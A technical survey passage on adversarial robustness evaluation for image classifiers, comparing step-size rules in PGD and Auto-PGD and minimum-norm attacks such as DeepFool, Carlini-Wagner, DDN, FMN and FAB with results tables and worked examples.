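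They then repeated PGD with five step sizes, always taking ten steps. The middle column of the table gives the largest change that each attack can make to a feature, starting from the clean record, when ε is 0.30. (The index for FGSM differs from the one above, which Rajhans and Khawarey attribute to a different test sample.)

| Attack | Largest possible change | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |
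| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

The experiment settles the question, but Rajhans and Khawarey's explanation of it is wrong. They write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget at ε = 0.30, and that at small budgets projection keeps clipping the steps, so the attack never reaches the boundary. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, which is a third of the 0.30 budget. At ε = 0.033, a feature whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit on the fourth step, and projection holds it there.

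The shortfall therefore occurs at the large budgets. Six of the ten budgets tested are above 0.10, and at these PGD could do no more than at 0.10. The table is consistent with this explanation, since PGD overtakes FGSM at a step size between 0.02 and 0.05, and 0.03 is the smallest step size at which ten steps cover the whole budget.

The arithmetic does not depend on the kind of data, so an attack on images with the same settings would fall short in the same way, although Rajhans and Khawarey also describe the effect as specific to tabular data rescaled in this way. They recommend a step of ε/T for each budget, which is the smallest that can reach ε in T steps. With ten steps of that size, a feature that moves the wrong way once ends at 0.8ε. Their strongest result came from a step of 0.10, more than three times ε/T at the largest budget.

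### Steps too large to settle

In plain PGD with a fixed step size, each perturbation depends only on the previous one, so an attack that returns to an earlier perturbation will repeat the same loop forever. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) save computation by storing a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stopping as soon as one recurs. This gives the same robust accuracy as running plain PGD to the end.

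They attacked 12 robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using a step of ε/4 and up to 1,000 iterations. On eight of the models, stopping early saved about 90% or more of the iterations. Among the images that survived on these eight, the median attack began to repeat itself within 33 to 88 iterations. On two other models, stopping early saved 42% and 46%. On the last two, both for CIFAR-100, the attack was usually still finding new points when the iterations ran out.

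Every observed cycle was on the boundary of the ball. Typically, some pixels stay at their limits while others step back and forth over a peak, as in the middle row of the one-pixel example. Many cycles alternated between two points, and cycles of four or more points were much more common on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet.

The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. On most of these models, a 1,000-step attack with a fixed step size did no more to a typical surviving image than an attack of fewer than 100 steps. A cycle also does not prove that the image is robust. If the model in the one-pixel example misclassified the image only for changes between 4.5 and 5.5, PGD would alternate between 4 and 6 and never find the error.

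### Fixed rules and schedules

The usual fixed step for L-infinity is between ε/10 and ε/4. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* compared six step sizes from ε to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with 150 iterations each. It chose ε/10 for L-infinity, ε/4 for L2 and ε/2 for L1, which were the best or close to the best on average. Doldo and colleagues used ε/4 for L-infinity in 2025, as did Durgule in 2026.

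Within this range, the exact step size usually makes little difference. On 18 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, changing the step size of plain PGD from ε/10 to ε/4 moved robust accuracy by at most 0.21 percentage points. Accuracy moved more on the other seven, and an evaluator cannot tell in advance whether a new defence will be as sensitive to step size as they were.

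One way to avoid this is to vary the step size at random. *WITCHcraft* (2019) tested this in a 40-step attack on Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model and got its best result with an average step of 3 on the 0 to 255 scale. Random steps did at least as well as fixed ones except when the average was very small, and their advantage was greatest at large averages, where a fixed step would oscillate most. In the same experiments, plain PGD with a better-tuned step also improved on Mądry and colleagues' results.

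A decaying schedule starts with large steps to explore the ball and ends with small ones to settle on a peak. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two such schedules from earlier 100-iteration attacks. One, used by GAMA-PGD, starts at 2ε and divides the step by ten at iteration 60 and again at 85. The last 15 steps, at 0.02ε each, can move a pixel by at most 0.3ε in total, so the attack can only refine the perturbation it has already found.

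The other schedule follows a cosine curve in two stages. With T iterations and a first stage of length T′, the step at iteration t is

ηₜ = ε(1 + cos(π(t − 1)/T′)) for t < T′,

ηₜ = ε(1 + cos(π(t − T′)/(T − T′))) for t ≥ T′.

With T = 100 and T′ = 50, the step size starts at 2ε, falls to ε at iteration 26 and is almost zero at iteration 49. At iteration 50 it jumps back to 2ε and declines again. The jump works much like a restart, except that the second stage begins where the first ended. The Probability Margin Attack, from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), uses the same two-stage schedule and adds random restarts.

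*PGD-Imp* (2024) scales a linear or cosine schedule so that the steps add up to ε. For example, four linearly declining steps would be 0.4ε, 0.3ε, 0.2ε and 0.1ε. The perturbation cannot leave the ball, and any pixel that reverses direction ends up inside its limit. This suits the method's purpose of making perturbations hard to see, but for measuring robustness it has the same drawback as a fixed step of ε/T.

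All these schedules fix the timing in advance, so they cut the step size at iteration 60 whether the loss is still rising or stopped rising at iteration 10.

### How Auto-PGD adapts the step

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, uses the attack's progress to determine when to reduce the step size. The evaluator does not need to set a step size, only the number of iterations N.

The step size η starts at 2ε, so that a single step can take a pixel across its whole interval. After an ordinary first step, each update under L-infinity has two parts:

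zₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + η sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The point z is where plain PGD would go. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous movement. In the one-pixel example, the first step takes the pixel from 0 to 8, where the gradient turns negative. Plain PGD would then jump to −8, but Auto-PGD goes to 8 + 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −2. For L2, the step uses the gradient divided by its L2 length instead of the gradient's sign. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the L1 version, in which each step changes only the pixel values with the largest gradient entries.

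Throughout the run, Auto-PGD remembers the point with the highest loss so far. At a series of checkpoints it considers whether to halve η, and it does so if either of two conditions holds:

- **Too little progress.** The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- **A stall.** Auto-PGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

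Whenever the attack halves the step size, it also returns to the best point found so far. A smaller step makes the search more local, and the area around that point is the most promising place to search.

The progress condition detects simple oscillation, because an attack that alternates between two points raises its loss on only half of its steps. It can miss longer cycles, such as one in which the loss rises for three steps and then drops back to where it began. In that cycle, 75% of the steps are improvements, but the attack makes no overall progress. The stall condition detects this case. It does not apply right after a halving, so a new step size has one full period to reach a new highest loss before this condition can halve it again.

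The checkpoints fall at fixed fractions p of the iterations, and Auto-PGD rounds pⱼN up to a whole number:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max{pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06}.

Each period is shorter than the last by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. The table shows the schedule for N = 100, and its last column gives the step size after each checkpoint if Auto-PGD halves it every time.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Improving steps needed | Next step size |
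|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

In a 100-step run, Auto-PGD keeps its initial step size after the first 22 steps only if at least 17 of them (75%, rounded up) raise the loss. It cannot reach ε/4, the usual fixed step size, before iteration 57, so it spends more than half the run on steps that most evaluators would consider too large.

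Because the checkpoints are fractions of N, a longer run also explores for longer. With 1,000 iterations, the step stays at 2ε for the first 220. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD, with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations, to PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, using two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 models. With a larger budget, Auto-PGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. The fixed-step runs soon levelled off, except those with very small steps, which did not give better results either. Auto-PGD reached the highest loss at every budget, and almost always the lowest robust accuracy.

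### Auto-PGD against PGD on 43 models

The larger test is Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 L-infinity models, which also supplied the earlier results on losses and momentum. It compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The best single version of PGD used momentum and a step of ε/4. The last column of the table, calculated from the per-model results, shows PGD's results when the evaluator picks the best of the six versions separately for each model.

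| Loss | Models where Auto-PGD was best | Auto-PGD, average | Best single PGD, average | PGD tuned per model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% | 53.64% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% | 49.27% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% | 48.76% |

Auto-PGD beats any single fixed setting by about one to two points on average. (The 32 wins with cross-entropy include two ties.) When PGD's step size is chosen separately for each model, the average advantage disappears with two of the losses and shrinks to about 0.2 points with DLR.

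With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD did worse than at least one version of PGD on 11 models. The difference was less than 0.1 points on five of them, but between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the remaining six, which was enough to reverse the average result. Without those six models, Auto-PGD was on average about 0.7 points better than the best single version of PGD and about 0.3 points better than PGD tuned per model, across 37 models.

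So roughly half of Auto-PGD's advantage on ordinary models remains after tuning. The comparison is also biased toward PGD, because choosing the best of six attacks takes six times as much computation. An evaluator could instead use that computation to give Auto-PGD more iterations or restarts.

Auto-PGD's gain over PGD varies by model. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 44.56%, compared with 44.81% for the best version of PGD. On an MNIST model by Wong and colleagues, the figures were 84.74% and 86.30%.

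### Why Auto-PGD lost on six models

Five of the six large gaps were on CIFAR-10 models, and in every case plain PGD with a step of 2ε performed best. The table gives robust accuracy under cross-entropy.

| Model | PGD with momentum, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | PGD with momentum, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 66.50% | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.48% | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% |
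| Kim and Wang | 58.23% | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% |
| Wang and Zhang, model 1 | 60.66% | 54.96% | 56.89% | 57.19% |
| Wang and Zhang, model 2 | 69.06% | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% |

Croce and Hein suspect that PGD with huge steps works like a random search on these models. If so, Auto-PGD's progress condition would hurt it. The loss in a random search seldom rises in at least three out of four steps, so the condition would keep halving the step size and narrowing the search.

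But the table suggests that momentum is the main cause. Auto-PGD did only slightly worse than PGD with momentum at a constant step size of 2ε. Plain PGD at the same step size, which has no momentum to shorten its jumps, did much worse.

The sixth model, an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues, does not fit the explanation as well. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 23.83%, while all six versions of PGD reduced it to between 20.2% and 20.6%, so PGD did not need a special step size to beat Auto-PGD. With the margin loss, every attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

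Step size was not the main problem on the five CIFAR-10 models either. AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 27% and 37%, far below every figure in the table. Even with a carefully tuned step size, a cross-entropy attack would have overestimated their robustness by more than 15 points.

### Does plain PGD do as well after all?

Doldo and colleagues claim that PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD. They tested both attacks with cross-entropy loss on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, allowing each up to 500 iterations per image. PGD made one long run, while Auto-PGD had five restarts. Robust accuracy was lower under PGD on five of the seven models, by 7 to 12 points on four of those five.

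These four results are doubtful. One is for a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, which Croce and Hein had already attacked with the same budget, loss, and number of iterations and restarts. The model's accuracy under Auto-PGD was 61.47% in their test but 69.35% in the later one, while its accuracy under plain PGD was nearly the same in both, at 61.86% and 62.02%. The most likely explanation is a fault in the later Auto-PGD runs, which may have affected the other three models too. On the three models without a large gap, Auto-PGD was better by 0.5 and 1.2 points on two and worse by 0.2 on the third, about what one would expect from the 2020 comparison.

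Doldo and colleagues argue more convincingly that PGD should restart from a new random point as soon as it begins to cycle. This uses the same budget better than Croce and Hein's comparison did, where each PGD run continued for its full 100 iterations even if it had begun to cycle. But when Doldo and colleagues tried this, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points and made no real difference on the two models where PGD rarely cycled.

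### What later work has changed

Later papers have continued to use the halving rule. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) kept the rule's checkpoints and both of its conditions but changed the loss. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) used Auto-PGD to generate training examples. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the full original rule in its AutoAttack evaluation, including the initial step size of 2ε and the return to the best point.

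Researchers who depart from the rule mostly have other aims. *SORA* (2026) estimates the step from the curvature of the loss for use in adversarial training, where an attack must be fast enough to run on every batch. The one-dimensional loss t − 5t², used earlier to show how FGSM can overshoot, illustrates the principle. Its slope at the start is 1 and its second derivative is −10. Dividing the slope by the size of the second derivative gives a step of 0.1, which lands exactly on the peak.

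*SORA* also considers when one step is enough, by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients at the first two PGD iterations. If the gradients are closely aligned, a single large step does about as well as several small ones. In catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of one-step adversarial training, the model resists one-step attacks but not iterated ones. The similarity then falls to about zero, so the second step is almost at right angles to the first, and no step size would make a one-step attack work.

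Other methods change the update itself, and so change what the step size means. Tao and colleagues' adaptive scaling, for instance, gives each pixel its own step. The basic Frank-Wolfe attack moves towards a chosen point at each iteration, and still needs a rule for how far to move. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that this attack reduced accuracy more than PGD did for all three types of model and both datasets tested, and suggests an adaptive rule that takes little computation as a possible improvement.

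Croce and Hein ran PGD with and without momentum, which isolates its effect, but they changed the halving rule and the return to the best point together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to Auto-PGD's performance. The cosine schedules have neither feature and still reduce the step from 2ε to almost nothing. Comparing Auto-PGD with a cosine-schedule attack that uses the same loss, momentum and number of restarts would show whether adjusting the step in response to progress works better than shrinking it on a fixed schedule.

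## How is the smallest successful perturbation found?

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary. Neural networks are not linear, so minimum-norm attacks apply the formula repeatedly to linear approximations, balance the size of the perturbation against a loss, or adjust the norm bound ε during the search.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

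Suppose a two-class classifier computes a score f(x) = w · x + b and predicts the true class while the score is positive. Adding δ changes the score by w · δ. By the reasoning that gave the best single step under each norm, a perturbation with L_p norm r can lower the score by at most r‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Mathematicians call ‖w‖_q the dual norm. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore

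r(x) = f(x) / ‖w‖_q.

For w = (3, −4) and a score, or margin, of 1, this gives:

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance | Closest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 (largest entry) | 0.25 | (0, 0.25) |
| L2 | 5 | 0.2 | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| L-infinity | 7 (sum of entries) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−0.143, 0.143) |

With more classes, each wrong class k has its own boundary with the true class y, at a distance of (z_y − z_k)/‖w_k − w_y‖_q. The nearest boundary does not always belong to the runner-up. For example, suppose the true class has a logit of 5 and the other two classes have logits of 4 and 2. If the dual norms of their weight differences from the true class are 1 and 6, the runner-up's boundary is at distance 1 and the third class's is at 0.5.

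### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula to networks. Their attack starts at the clean image and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the logits at the current point and, for every wrong class k, the gradient difference v_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y.
2. Estimate the distance to each wrong class as (z_y − z_k)/‖v_k‖₂, and choose the class with the smallest estimate.
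3. Move by (z_y − z_k)v_k/‖v_k‖₂², which would land exactly on the boundary if the network were linear.

DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Since the steps often converge to the boundary, it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. Under L-infinity, each step is (z_y − z_k)sign(v_k)/‖v_k‖₁. With two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. The evaluator does not have to set a step size.

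DeepFool usually changed the prediction in fewer than three iterations. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's L2 norm.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack (Szegedy and colleagues) | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | not run | 4.7% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the L-BFGS attack took more than 50. The comparison with FGSM is less fair because FGSM used one ε for all images, the smallest that caused errors on 90% of them, and because its step suits L-infinity rather than L2. FGSM's perturbations were still roughly two to three times as large as DeepFool's when measured in L-infinity.

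DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches and has no step that moves back towards the clean image, so it can overshoot. Suppose the true class's lead is 1 − s − s² at distance s along the gradient direction. The slope at the start is −1, so DeepFool takes a step of 1. The model already misclassifies the image beyond s = 0.618, so the perturbation, after the final scaling, is 65% longer than necessary.

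DeepFool can also reach the boundary at a point farther from the clean image than necessary. Suppose the lead depends on two pixel changes, a and b, as 1 − a − ab. At the clean image, where both are 0, changing b alone does not affect the lead, so DeepFool changes only a and returns (1.02, 0). The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.724, 0.380), at a distance of 0.818. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

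### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to Szegedy and colleagues' idea of minimising a weighted sum of distance and loss, and tested its parts one by one. Their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max{max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t, −κ}

and t is the target class. The loss f is the margin loss, cut off at −κ. With κ = 0, their usual setting, the loss stops pushing once the target has the highest logit, and only the distance still matters. A larger κ produces a more confident error.

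To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimises w, which can take any value, with Adam.

In the linear example with margin 1 and weights (3, −4), moving a distance s in the best direction lowers the margin by 5s, so the objective is s² + c · max{1 − 5s, 0}. If c is below 0.08, the minimum is at s = 2.5c, which falls short of the boundary. If c is 0.08 or more, the minimum is at the correct distance of 0.2.

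On a network, a large c also leads to larger perturbations, because the first steps follow the loss almost alone and head towards the easiest error to reach rather than the closest. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. This c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one 70% of the time, and within 30% 98% of the time.

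*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven candidate losses, using 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c, the constant that weights the loss against distance. For random targets on MNIST, the average L2 distance was 3.47 with the margin loss and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Three losses based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. One of them, which penalises a target probability below 0.5, needed an average c of a million. Its gradient is tiny near the clean image and grows exponentially during the attack, so no single c can balance the loss against distance throughout the run.

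The tanh substitution mattered much less than the loss. When Carlini and Wagner used the margin loss and clipped the pixels after each step, the average distance was 3.41, slightly smaller than with tanh.

Replacing the L2 norm with the L-infinity norm in this objective did not work. The gradient of the L-infinity norm affects only the largest entry of δ, so two entries of nearly equal size can take turns being the largest while the attack makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every pixel change by the amount it exceeded a threshold τ. The attack starts at τ = 1, lowers τ by 10% each time it gets all the changes below τ, and stops when it cannot. It needs about 41 reductions to reach 0.013, the average distance for random targets on CIFAR-10.

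For untargeted L2 attacks, Carlini and Wagner reported average distances of 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 2.11, 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. Their re-implementation of DeepFool may account for much of the gap. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran a public implementation of DeepFool on networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10, its average distance was 0.18, close to the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.15. On ImageNet, DeepFool's average was lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of the images.

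### The defeat of defensive distillation

The Carlini-Wagner attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues. They trained a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a "temperature" T, then used its output probabilities to train a second network of the same shape, also at temperature T. After training, they set the second network's temperature to 1. On MNIST, raising T from 1 to 100 reduced the success rate of the attack they tested from 91% to 0.5%.

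Training a network at temperature T makes its logits about T times as large. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit L1 norm of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. At temperature 1, logits this large usually make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as described earlier.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) first showed that a standard attack needed only slight changes to break defensive distillation, mainly shrinking the logits again. The modified attack reached the target class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's later attack uses the logits directly and succeeded on every image. The table compares its average distances for random targets.

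| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This fits their MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbation distances rose by about 80%. They were still very small, far smaller than a 0.5% attack success rate had suggested. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the defence, then the state of the art, lasted less than a year.

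One result remained unexplained. Dividing the logits by T should also repair FGSM, but distillation still resisted it.

### Learning the constant during the attack

The search over c is slow. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took over 35 hours on one graphics card. A fixed c cannot replace the search, because the best value for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained models often needed higher values.

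An alternative is to update the constant within a single run. Optimisation theory calls such a constant a multiplier, λ. Let m be the true class's lead, which is positive while the attack is failing. A primal-dual method alternates between lowering ‖δ‖₂² + λm by changing δ, and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max{0, λ + ρm},

where ρ sets how fast λ changes. A failing attack makes λ grow, so the loss counts for more, and a perturbation that goes too far makes λ shrink.

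In the linear example, the best distance for a given λ is s = 2.5λ, which leaves a lead of 1 − 5s. With ρ = 0.04, λ goes from 0 to 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.075, and approaches 0.08, the threshold that a search over c would have to find. But with ρ = 1, λ alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

An augmented Lagrangian method prevents this by adding a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)m², while the attack is failing. In the linear example with ρ = 1, λ is 0.074 after one update and 0.0796 after two.

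*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the textbook augmented Lagrangian method was not competitive as an attack, partly because of the amount of computation it needs. The textbook method minimises over δ until convergence before each update of λ. The paper's attack, ALMA, updates both at every step and uses a moving average of the multipliers to reduce their fluctuations. It also adapts the learning rate to the distance being measured. ALMA works with the L1 and L2 norms and with measures of visual similarity, including LPIPS, which compares features that a network extracts from two images.

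*PDPGD* (2021), short for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, adds a proximal step to the primal-dual approach. After a gradient step on the loss has produced some δ, a proximal step replaces it with the vector u that minimises

½‖u − δ‖₂² + t‖u‖_p,

where t controls how strongly the step shrinks the perturbation. For L2, this shortens δ by t. For L-infinity, it lowers all the largest entries together to a common level. With t = 0.1, for example, (0.5, 0.49, 0.1) becomes (0.445, 0.445, 0.1). This avoids the problem that Carlini and Wagner had with the L-infinity norm, where the gradient reduced only one entry at a time.

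### Searching over ε with a fixed-budget attack

An evaluator can also turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by running it at several budgets and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Bisection is the usual way to choose the budgets. The next run uses a smaller budget if the attack succeeds and a larger one if it fails, so each run halves the remaining interval. Narrowing the interval [0, 32/255] to a width of 0.25/255 takes seven runs. With 100 PGD steps per run, that makes 700 steps, or 3,500 with five restarts at each budget.

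Carlini and Wagner searched over ε in a similar way to compare FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM) with their own L-infinity attack. The table gives the average L-infinity distance on CIFAR-10 for BIM and their attack.

| Target class | BIM with a search over ε | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.0078 | 0.0092 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Hardest | 0.023 | 0.019 |

Searching over ε with BIM found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack for the easiest target and nearly as small ones for random targets. Carlini and Wagner also describe their attack as about ten times slower. Searching over ε is therefore a reasonable choice under L-infinity, where fixed-budget attacks are strong. FGSM did much worse because, for 49% of the images, no ε made its single step reach a random target.

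Bisection relies on the attack succeeding at every budget above the smallest one where it succeeds. A perfect attack would do so, but a real one can fail at a large budget and succeed at a smaller one, as the one-step attack on ImageNet did for some images. If the attack fails by chance at one budget, the search discards all smaller budgets and reports a distance that is too large.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation. A successful perturbation is often smaller than ε, so its norm can replace ε as the upper end of the interval. The next run can also start from the perturbation the last one found, as Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack does when it lowers τ.

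### Changing ε at every step

Restarting the attack for each budget wastes much of the work. Rony and colleagues' attack, called DDN for "decoupled direction and norm", changes the budget after every gradient step instead. It has no penalty term, so there is no c to find. Each step has four parts:

1. If the current image causes an error, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
2. Take a step of length α along the cross-entropy gradient.
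3. Rescale the perturbation so that its L2 norm is exactly ε.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range.

The gradient thus determines only the direction of the perturbation, whose size depends on whether the attack is succeeding. The length of each step does not depend on the gradient's magnitude, so the attack is unaffected by cross-entropy gradients, which can grow by orders of magnitude as it runs. Rony and colleagues started at ε = 1, used γ = 0.05 and reduced α from 1 to 0.01 over the run. They chose γ so that 100 reductions could shrink ε to the size of a one-level change in a single 8-bit pixel.

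In the example where the lead is 1 − a − ab, DDN first reaches (1.05, 0), almost the same point as DeepFool. The gradient there has a nonzero b component, so the next step leads to about (0.92, 0.38), at a distance of ε = 0.9975. Further 5% cuts to ε succeed down to 0.855, but the next, to 0.812, fails because the nearest error is at a distance of 0.818. After that, ε alternately rises and falls by 5%. Each pair of changes multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the attack approaches the boundary in net steps of 0.25% rather than 5%.

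The table gives the median L2 distance in Rony and colleagues' untargeted tests on ordinary networks. For each failed attack, they used the distance to a uniform grey image. Cinà and colleagues explain that the median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. The last column gives the average number of gradient computations on ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Gradients |
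|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 1.412 | 0.145 | 0.398 | 21,309 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps, one c | 1.641 | 0.162 | 0.959 | 48 |
| DeepFool | 2.291 | 0.150 | 0.266 | 41 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.451 | 0.133 | 0.323 | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.434 | 0.132 | 0.319 | 1,000 |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 3% of the full Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. It attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under ten minutes. Using ten times as many steps improved the median by only about 1%.

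DeepFool had the smallest median perturbation on ImageNet, but the comparison is probably unfair to DDN, which rounded its images to 256 levels at every step. An L2 perturbation of 0.32, spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an ImageNet image, changes each value by about a sixth of a level, and rounding would remove it. DDN therefore had to find perturbations concentrated on fewer pixels.

Adversarially trained models separated the attacks more clearly. The table gives median distances for Mądry and colleagues' models.

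| Model | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | DDN, 1,000 steps | Smallest of the three per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.107 | 5.295 | 1.899 | 1.831 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.605 | 0.958 | 0.588 | 0.580 |

On MNIST, DeepFool's median perturbation was almost three times as large as that of the combined attacks. At an L2 budget of 1.5, an evaluator using only DeepFool would have measured a robust accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 69.9% using only DDN and 67.3% using all three attacks.

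The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues also adapts ε, and extends the approach from L2 to L0, L1 and L-infinity. It alternates between an ε-step and a δ-step. The ε-step lowers ε by a fraction γ while the image is misclassified, and raises it when the image is classified correctly again. The δ-step moves the perturbation along the normalised gradient and projects it back onto the ε-ball if it has left the ball. Unlike DDN, which always places the perturbation on the surface of the ball, FMN can leave it inside.

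*HO-FMN* (2024) describes FMN as starting with no limit on ε so that it can look for a first error. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN found smaller perturbations than existing L0, L1 and L-infinity attacks, and found them faster. In L2 it performed about as well as the best existing attacks.

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) turns FMN's loss, optimiser update function and step-size schedule into inputs that can be varied, and *HO-FMN* continues this approach. Since the best loss and step size for PGD differ between models, tuning should help FMN on some models too. But the trial runs also use queries, so a fair comparison with an untuned attack has to count them.

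### Following the boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keeps DeepFool's linear approximation and corrects its main faults. At the current point x, it finds the nearest linearised boundary in the same way. It then computes two moves to that boundary, d from x and d₀ from the clean image x₀, and combines them:

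x ← (1 − θ)(x + ηd) + θ(x₀ + ηd₀), with θ = min{‖d‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d₀‖), 0.1}.

The second term pulls the search towards the point on the boundary that is closest to the clean image. Near the boundary d is small, so θ is small as well. The linear approximation comes from x and may be poor as far away as x₀, so the attack should then stay close to x. The factor η = 1.05 helps it cross the boundary. (The settings given here are for MNIST and CIFAR-10.)

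DeepFool ignores the pixel range when it computes a move, then clips the result. FAB finds the exact closest point on the linearised boundary that lies within the pixel range, which takes O(d log d) operations for d pixel values. It needs clipping only because it then lengthens the move by 5%.

When FAB finds a misclassified point, it records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. It then moves 10% of the way back to the clean image and continues. In the example with lead 1 − a − ab, the first three misclassified points are at distances of 1.05, 0.96 and 0.90 from the clean image. After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between the clean image and the closest misclassified point for the place where the prediction changes. This search takes three forward passes and removes most of any remaining overshoot.

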